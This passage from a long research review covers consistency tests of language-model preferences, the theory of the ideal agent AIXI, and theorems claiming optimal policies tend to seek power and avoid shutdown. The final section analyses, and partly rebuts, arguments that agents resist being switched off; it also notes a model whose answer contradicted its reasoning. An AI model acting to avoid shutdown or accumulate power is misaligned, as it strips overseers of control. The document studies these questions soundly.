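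| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models largely respect the economic content of a choice but are also influenced by irrelevant features. When both options were the same portfolio under different labels, several models picked the same label almost every time. Adding a portfolio that no sensible investor would buy also changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 on that test means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed by a factor of about 15.

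The perfect scores for continuity are weaker evidence than they appear. The test starts with a portfolio that the model ranks below the fixed one and ends with a portfolio that it ranks above, so the model's preference has to reverse somewhere in between, and a sudden jump would pass as well as a gradual change. The label "independence" is also misleading, because here it concerns a third option on the menu, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom concerns a third lottery mixed into both options. The experiment therefore did not test the axiom that people violate in the Allais paradox.

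### Tests that found widespread violations

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with questions about money and ethics. They found that models that write out their reasoning before answering satisfy the axioms more often than models that answer immediately. They consider the latter so unreliable, even on basic requirements, that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

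Models that answer without reasoning first also did poorly on moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) took seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, and described a violation of each in one sentence. They asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two violations was worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. For each set, they checked whether any ranking of the principles could account for the choices.

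| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts the more probable answer to every pair | 36 of 60 |
| A single ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one at random each time | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of rankings can fail to fit judgments that a single ranking fits. Suppose a model always judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z. Every ranking in the mixture must then rank X worse than Z, so a mixture can fit only if the model always judges X worse than Z. If the model does so only half the time, no mixture fits, although the single ranking X, Y, Z, from worst to best, still meets the weakest standard.

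GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. By contrast, Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which people's choices, including their moral judgements, were transitive under suitable statistical models. The axiom people usually violate is independence, which their experiment did not test.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments with the most direct bearing on the axioms treated the same problems in different ways.

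| Experiment | Completeness | Order of options | Goal stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Decisive choices | Both orders pooled | None |
| Tak and colleagues | Same choice in both orders | A change of choice counts as a violation | Maximise money, for continuity and independence |
| Buchanan and Foster | Reply is a listed label | Orders averaged before most tests | None |
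| Wasson and colleagues | Not scored | Each order tested separately | None |

The order of the options accounts for much of the disagreement. Buchanan and Foster measured how often seven of their models picked the same position in both orders, so that position decided which portfolio they chose. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good. Tak and colleagues would count such reversals as failures of completeness. Buchanan and Foster cancel them out by averaging before they check transitivity, and report the order effect under reflexivity.

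In 26 of the 30 cases in the moral experiment, reversing the order changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one case, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but ranked it second least bad when the order was reversed.

Averaging over such answers can produce a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose that a model's probabilities of judging one act worse than another are as follows:

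| | X worse than Y | Y worse than Z | X worse than Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reversed order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The answers form a cycle in each order, but their averages rank X worst, then Y, then Z. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over orders and levels of severity, which gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Three of those four models had not shown that ranking in any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled orders, so their low rate of cycles does not show that a model's answers would be transitive in either order alone.

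Averaging over different orders of the options is still a reasonable way to test whether their content has any consistent influence, and psychologists vary the order of questions for the same reason. But the average is a poor guide to the answer a user will get, since a user normally asks once, with the options in one order.

Whether a study scores single triples or whole sets matters nearly as much. Buchanan and Foster report the share of triples that are consistent, whereas a moral set passes only if all 35 of its triples are consistent. If each triple had a 98% chance of being consistent, independently of the others, only about 49% of sets would pass. The triples are not in fact independent, because they share pairs, but the calculation shows that a transitivity score of 0.98 and a pass rate of 60% can describe similar behaviour.

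Each figure also needs to be compared with what random guessing would produce. Buchanan and Foster only count triples in which P beats Q and Q beats R, so a model that answered at random would score about 0.5. Random answers would produce a full ranking of seven principles in about 0.2% of sets, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible answer patterns are rankings. The 60% in the moral experiment is therefore far above chance, though well short of full compliance.

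### Forced choices and missing preferences

The completeness axiom requires a preference or indifference between any two options, and none of these scores measures quite that. Buchanan and Foster's lowest score, 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, means that the model put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels. They mention that some models are trained to begin answers with formatting characters such as asterisks, and we can't infer anything about preferences from an asterisk. Conversely, a model that always replied with the first label would score 1.000 without having any preference.

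A forced choice cannot detect a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Tak and colleagues count "incomparable" as a violation, but their sample prompts allow only the answers A, B or "Indifferent", so a model that follows instructions cannot report a gap.

A gap in an agent's preferences persists when one option improves slightly, and the order effects look a little like such a gap. When position decides a comparison in both orders, slightly raising the return on one portfolio will often leave the choice unchanged. An agent would behave this way if it had a gap and settled it by taking the first option listed, but also if it had complete preferences plus a fixed bias towards one position, which is the model that Buchanan and Foster fit to their data. These explanations are hard to distinguish using choices alone, and averaging the two orders assumes the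 second.

### Instructions to maximise money

Tak and colleagues test continuity and independence with prompts that give the model the goal of maximising its monetary gain. In the continuity test, the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays either $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. It passes if its choice switches only once. A model that has accepted the goal can pass by calculating the lottery's average payoff, so the test measures arithmetic and obedience at least as much as preferences.

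Their sample question for independence is easier still. The model should prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would presumably have answered it correctly, since one option is plainly better. A model could score highly on questions like this and still make the popular choices in the Allais paradox.

Reasoning probably helps partly because it makes such calculations possible. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected money even when not told to, and anyone who always does that satisfies all four axioms for lotteries over money. But reasoning does not reliably remove order effects. When Buchanan and Foster told four models to explain themselves before choosing, the bias towards one position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of picking the first of two equally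 good portfolios rose from about 54% to 93%. These models had not been set up as reasoning models, which may explain the difference.

A reasoning model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it could not receive money and should reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. A scorer who saw only the reply would record a preference for more money.

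### What follows from a high score

Andrews explains how much a perfect score can establish. A theorem about budget choices by the economist Sydney Afriat states that a finite set of purchases fits some sensible utility function exactly when it contains no contradictions like the shopper's, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. If a model passes this check, no further test of the same purchases can show it to be inconsistent. The result covers only those purchases, and many different utility functions usually fit them. Savage's axioms, by contrast, concern every conceivable act, so no finite experiment can confirm them.

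A model can also keep a high score while its apparent goal changes. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk by a number β, and give a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

The estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.0091. When the same options were presented in a more compact format, it fell to about 0.00015, about one-sixtieth as large. The difference can change which of two portfolios the model should choose. Suppose one has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%. The first estimate gives them utilities of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the model should choose the safer one. The second gives about 5.0 and 11.7, so it should choose the riskier one. The model's transitivity score was at least 0.99 in both formats.

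Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of this model towards two chosen values of β, one close to indifference to risk and one well above it. Both copies came out near their targets, with perfect monotonicity scores and transitivity scores of at least 0.958. Tak and colleagues changed a model's attitude to risk with prompts alone. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B normally gambled when gambling had the better average payoff, but almost never did so after a prompt told it to act afraid. Prompts of this kind lowered its axiom scores only modestly. To show that a model has a stable goal, researchers would have to find roughly the same utilities across wordings, roles and situations, which the axioms do not require.

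The experiments provide even less evidence about long tasks, because they consist of separate questions, and Buchanan and Foster ran each of theirs in a fresh session. An AI agent that was offered the trades of a money pump during a long task would normally see its earlier trades when it considered the next one. If its separate answers form a cycle, it might then notice that it was paying to return to where it began. But a model whose separate answers are transitive might change its ranking as the record of the task grew. Another party might also write the list of options and choose their order. That party could get the model to choose the options it favored in many close comparisons without ever finding a cycle.

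## What does the theory of AIXI say about machines that can be built?

An agent with consistent preferences can still be bad at predicting what its actions will lead to, because Savage's axioms allow it any probabilities that are consistent with each other. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, that starts from one particular set of probabilities. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, treats simpler ones as more likely, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003) claimed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* to have strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". No computer can carry out the full calculation, so we can use the theory to learn about real machines only through approximations and comparisons.

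### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. In the simplest version it runs for a fixed number of cycles, m. Its interaction history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

Each hypothesis about the environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The programs run on a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program. AIXI discards a program as soon as its output differs from what happened. Infinitely many programs always remain, so AIXI needs weights. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting, now called the Solomonoff prior, for prediction in the 1960s.

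Suppose that AIXI can press one of two buttons in each cycle, and that only two of the remaining programs matter:

| | Length | Relative weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 bits | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 12 bits | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

The first program is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight (0.8 versus 0.2). With one press left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI presses left. With two presses left, it presses right first. The reward will reveal which program is correct, so this plan is worth 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, whereas starting with the left button is worth 2. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to add more to later reward than exploring takes away from immediate reward.

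The general rule is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. That sum gives the weight of one possible complete history, and the square brackets contain the reward that AIXI would still collect in it. The other sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. Maximising and averaging alternate because AIXI will know its earlier rewards by the time it chooses later actions. "Arg max" means that the rule returns the best action and not its value.

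### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, w(ν) is the weight of an environment, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. This formalises their verbal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

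No agent has a higher expected reward under the prior than AIXI, though other agents can get more reward in particular environments (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). This expected reward is an average over environments, and AIXI is essentially defined as the agent that maximises it, so the result is only as interesting as the average itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the result fairly trivial because of this definition.

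That average depends on the choice of U, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and every universal machine has its own language. The choice matters little for prediction, because a compiler of fixed length can translate one machine's programs into another's. Changing the machine therefore changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, a result mathematicians call an invariance theorem.

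Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no guarantee of recovering from a bad prior. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it corrects its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A bad prior can stop the agent from ever taking the action that would expose the mistake.

### A prior that stops AIXI from learning

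Leike and Hutter's main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Now define an environment called Hell, which behaves exactly as the ordinary Solomonoff mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows this policy. After a single deviation, Hell pays zero reward for ever. Finally, choose a small number ε and build a new prior:

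ξ′ = ½ Hell + (ε/2) ξ,

where ξ is the ordinary mixture. The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal. It corresponds to a universal machine on which the program for Hell happens to be very short.

If ε is 0.1, Hell has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture 0.05, or about 91% and 9% of the total. As long as AIXI presses left, both parts make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change these shares. Pressing right would earn nothing in Hell and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. If the left button pays 0.2 on average and the right button would always pay 1, AIXI will never learn that the right button pays more.

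The same construction works for any computable policy, including very poor ones. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets one bit in three right. AIXI will then score 1/3, while guessing by coin toss would score 1/2. Only an agent that considers nothing beyond the next reward is immune, because the later rewards it expects don't affect its choices.

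The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. We can make any given AIXI one of the least intelligent agents by this measure if we choose which action leads to which reward. We can also choose a prior under which doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like.

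These worst-case results show that some universal machines make AIXI perform very badly, but they don't show that a typical one does. Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require a short compiler between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but then the reference machine has to be chosen, which raises the same problem. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the procedure never converges.

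AIXI's lack of exploration also causes problems when the prior isn't contrived. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter explain that if an agent values early rewards more than late ones, it has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) still listed this among the senses in which AIXI is optimal. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones.

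No policy, however foolish, is beaten by another that does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For example, a policy that always presses left and a cleverer policy must differ after some history. If they first differ in the tenth cycle, when the cleverer policy presses right, a short program can reproduce the first nine cycles and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it presses right. The cleverer policy does worse in this environment. A program of this kind exists for any two different policies.

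| Standard of optimality | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|
| No policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Yes, but so does every policy |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | Yes, if the score uses AIXI's own universal machine |
| In every computable environment, behaviour approaches the optimum | No, and no agent can |
| In every computable environment, behaviour approaches the optimum on average over time | No, but an agent called BayesExp does |

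BayesExp is a version of AIXI with extra exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. But extra exploration requires BayesExp to try even actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the last standard in the table by falling into a trap, because once no good options remain, it is easy to do as well as possible.

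These difficulties disappear in a restricted class of environments, Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state. No mistake is permanent there, and a Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the distant future comes to act optimally. The theory therefore applies much better to a game that restarts after every loss than to a robot that can fall down the stairs and break.

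### Assumptions that real agents break

AIXI needs unlimited computation. Hutter designed a limited version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t, and its computation time grows as t × 2^l. Even if programs are limited to 100 bits and one step each, this comes to more than 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Like AIXI, AIXItl can also fail because of a bad prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

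A second assumption is realisability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, Bayesian learning can fail in ways that more evidence does not fix. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, and initially thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin is in fact fair, the agent will be 98% sure of the first hypothesis whenever heads are ahead by ten, and 98% sure of the second whenever tails are ahead by ten. If the tosses continue without end, both situations will keep recurring.

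Some guarantees hold without realisability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian's predictions can never be much worse in total than those of any one of its hypotheses. If a program starts with a weight of 1/1024, the agent's cumulative prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that program's by at most 10. But this bound covers only predictions, and the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realisability.

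AIXI cannot satisfy that assumption in a world that contains AIXI. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them fully describes such a world. Two AIXIs playing against each other are therefore both wrong about their opponent from the start. Machines that people can build are computable, but their limited size creates a similar difficulty. To model its surroundings in every detail, such a machine would have to model itself in every detail, and it has no room for a complete copy of itself plus everything else.

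The remaining assumption is that a boundary separates the agent from the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage or alter her, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI's formula cannot represent an action that destroys the computer it runs on. At most, AIXI could learn to predict low rewards after certain actions, and it cannot learn from an accident that destroys it.

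The boundary also gives "what would happen if I did this?" a clear meaning. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong without one. An agent that knows its own program can take $5 or $10. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One such sentence, P, is "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5 and get $5. P would then be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false first half counts as true. So the agent can show that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

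### Attempts to put AIXI inside its world

In the simplest repair, the agent predicts its own actions along with the rest of the history, instead of treating them as choices made from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

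Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a very easy environment, in which the reward always equals the action (0 or 1). For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this rule. Such a sequence has to be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks it. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so whether it would learn the rule in practice is still open.

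The failure has a simple fix. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the next symbol add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions an adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

We can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies or as the agent's ignorance about what comes next. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at ½. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2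 is worth 2/3. If we instead rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, always taking action 2 is worth 2 and is the better choice. Both readings are mathematically valid, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

Wyeth and Hutter consider another approach, reflective AIXI, an excellent way to deal with embeddedness. This agent's hypotheses are programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do, and that answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. The agent can itself be one of these programs, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains it. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited time to think, which they call a serious limitation of the approach.

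Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, wants to give up the idea of a separate agent. He compares the idea of a software mind acting through hardware to Descartes's idea of a soul acting through the body. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so in his view no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective. He cites Leike and Hutter's result as an example, but it fits this argument only loosely. The universal machine in their proofs sets the agent's prior, and it need not be the hardware that the agent runs on. Two different computers can run the same program with the same prior and take the same actions.

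Bennett describes mind and environment as a single set of states, and derives an upper limit on intelligence that he regards as objective. The limit holds for a given "abstraction layer", which specifies what a system can represent, and it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other weighting would imply that the environment favors some goals. But equal weighting is also a choice, and a machine working in a hospital will not face all possible tasks equally often.

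### AIXI as an upper bound

Demski and Garrabrant do not reject AIXI for being impossible to run, which they compare to a programmer dismissing an abstract model that a theorist never meant to run. We can use AIXI to understand the part of real agency that consists of approximate Bayesian updating over good enough hypotheses. But they think embedded agents must also solve problems of a different kind, which no approximation to AIXI will address.

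*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report to which both Hutter and Legg contributed, makes more use of the theory. Genewein and colleagues place machines on a scale inspired by the Legg–Hutter score. In their usage, AGI is about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AIXI is at the top of the scale, and real systems can approach it but never reach it. They add that it is fair to compare AIXI with a learning algorithm rather than a trained language model, because the trained model has already seen a great deal of data and AIXI starts with none.

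Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and they could not, since nobody can compute it for any real system. It also excludes very little as a bound. AIXI has the maximum score, but we cannot infer from this how close a machine with finite memory and power could get. For real limits on superintelligence, they turn mostly to other sources, such as the speed of light, the energy needed for computation and the time experiments take.

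Some of their claims for AIXI are also stronger than Leike and Hutter's results support. AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting only relative to its prior, and a dogmatic prior makes it stop exploring, yet they write that it solves the trade-off automatically. They acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, but say that people often consider it irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can simulate another with a fixed overhead. That argument is sound for prediction but not for action, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior can keep to the wrong policy forever.

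### Approximations and experiments

The best-known working approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. It replaces AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and estimates the value of its plans from random samples. Its success on these games was experimental evidence that AIXI could inspire a useful design. That success did not follow from the theory, because the optimality theorem covers neither the smaller class of models nor the sampling.

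In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games. Three years later, a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih reported an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games, trained separately on each. It used a neural network and no part of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern progress.

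Newer work connects the theory with the neural networks that people use. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine. Short programs would turn up in such data as often as the Solomonoff prior requires, so a network that learned to predict the data perfectly would be carrying out Solomonoff's method. The team trained several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. Peter Bloem, in *Universal Pre-training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025), extended the approach to real data and found that networks trained first on the output of random computations then learned faster and generalised better.

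These experiments make it more plausible that a trainable network can learn very general methods of prediction. They support the predictive half of AIXI, which was already the stronger half because prediction has an invariance theorem and needs no exploration. They don't test how such a network would choose actions.

Building on this work, Genewein and colleagues argue that training a language model on internet text also rewards it for compressing a very wide range of data, so one can regard the model as a rough, resource-limited version of Solomonoff's method. Adding search and planning would then give something like AIXI. They conclude that current methods could perhaps lead to superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", but call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. A limit theorem does not show how fast a method approaches the limit, and they note that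 brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. Researchers have to measure today's training methods to find out whether they do much better.

### Bounded optimality

Wang makes limited resources part of what intelligence is. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian chose to make them part of what optimal means, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). AIXI is the best policy, whether or not any machine could carry it out. Russell and Subramanian instead ask for the best program for a given machine M:

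l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the average utility that M achieves in the environments E when it runs the program l. The time a program spends thinking counts against it, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

AIXI's definition leaves out how long an agent takes to think, so it cannot express how the best program for a machine depends on the machine's speed. Suppose a mail-sorting machine receives a letter every second and misroutes any letter it hasn't decided on by the time the next one arrives. A quick program takes half a second per letter and is right 90% of the time. A careful program picks the right destination 99% of the time, but it takes three seconds, so the machine misroutes every letter. The quick program is therefore better on this machine. On a computer four times as fast, the careful program takes three quarters of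 a second and sorts 99% of letters correctly, so it is better there.

A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. A real machine could therefore meet the ideal of bounded optimality exactly. But the best program is hard to find, because even a small memory allows far too many programs to test. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, once the problems are hard enough, it does at least as well on a faster machine as the best program would on the original machine. The faster machine's speed advantage must be a fixed factor that stays the same however hard the problems become.

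Bounded optimality removes the assumption of unlimited computation, but the designer must still decide which environments to include in E and how to weight them. A program that is best on average for English addresses may be useless in Japan. For mail sorting, engineers can specify the environment fairly well by collecting a large sample of letters and timing the conveyor belt. Bounded optimality also doesn't explain the agent's own uncertainty about its world, because the designer compares the programs from outside. Demski and Garrabrant make this criticism of a related proposal by Orseau and Mark Ring, in which a designer with superhuman intelligence selects an agent to place in the universe.

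## Do power-seeking theorems predict how trained systems behave?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, have reasons to pursue many of the same means. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Even a machine without a survival instinct can have a reason to stay on, because staying on helps with almost any task. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar arguments about resources and self-improvement. Most of these means are forms of power, so many researchers worry that capable machines will by default try to gain power over people.

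Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems about optimal policies. They revised the theorems substantially for publication in 2021. The dispute is over what the theorems imply about the systems that developers train.

### The permutation argument

Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can go to state A or state B. It remains forever in whichever of the three end states it picks and collects that state's reward at every step. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and we can assign them to the end states in six ways.

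| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six permutations because two of the three end states are available only to an agent that stays on. The agent does not value survival in any of the permutations. If 99 of 100 end states required staying on, and all had different rewards, staying on would be optimal in 99% of permutations.

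Turner and colleagues generalise this argument to Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. They keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same numbers among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second. This definition compares how many permutations favour each option, not how probable those permutations are.

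They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, V* is the total reward that an optimal policy yields starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If the six permutations in the table are equally likely, shutdown has a power of 2, its average reward. The state in which the agent is on and has yet to choose between A and B has a power of 8/3, or about 2.67, because the better of the two has a reward of 3 in four permutations and 2 in the other two.

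The theorems compare sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping the labels "shutdown" and "A" turns a shut-down agent's only option into one of the options of an agent that is still on. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot otherwise reach, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions.

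One theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For any given state, most reward functions lead such an agent not to settle there if it could stay for ever in another state instead. An agent that has shut down can't move to another state, so it can avoid settling there only by never shutting down. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, an optimal player avoids the nearest ghost, even though few of these reward functions resemble the normal score.

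Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Detours, chance and cycles

Gaining more power is not always worth the trouble. Turner explained why in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to the first version of the work, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with how he interpreted his main theorem. In his example, a student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school gives her more power because she can still go to college afterward. If each career's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of three careers has an average reward of 3/4, and the best of two has an average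 of 2/3. But two times out of three her best career requires college, and then trade school is a waste of time. Turner concluded that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought". The later version of the work has new theorems that avoid the mistake, and an appendix uses an environment with the same probabilities to show that seeking power can be a detour.

Chance can also break the argument. The proofs require that relabelling the outcomes can turn shutdown into an exact copy of an option the agent has if it stays on. Suppose an agent that stays on has to press one of two unreliable buttons. One leads to A with a probability of 70% and to B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The agent can choose shutdown for certain but cannot choose A or B for certain, so no relabelling produces the copy. If the rewards 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes in each of the six possible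 ways, shutdown is the best choice in four of them, because pressing a button yields at most 7 on average whenever shutdown is worth 9 or 10.

| Reward for shutdown | Best expected reward from staying on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | Shut down |
| 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Shut down |
| 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | Stay on |

Each row covers two permutations, so shutdown is now optimal in four of the six. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, staying on is again optimal in four. The definition requires a majority (or a tie) for every starting set of rewards, so it is no longer true that most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy.

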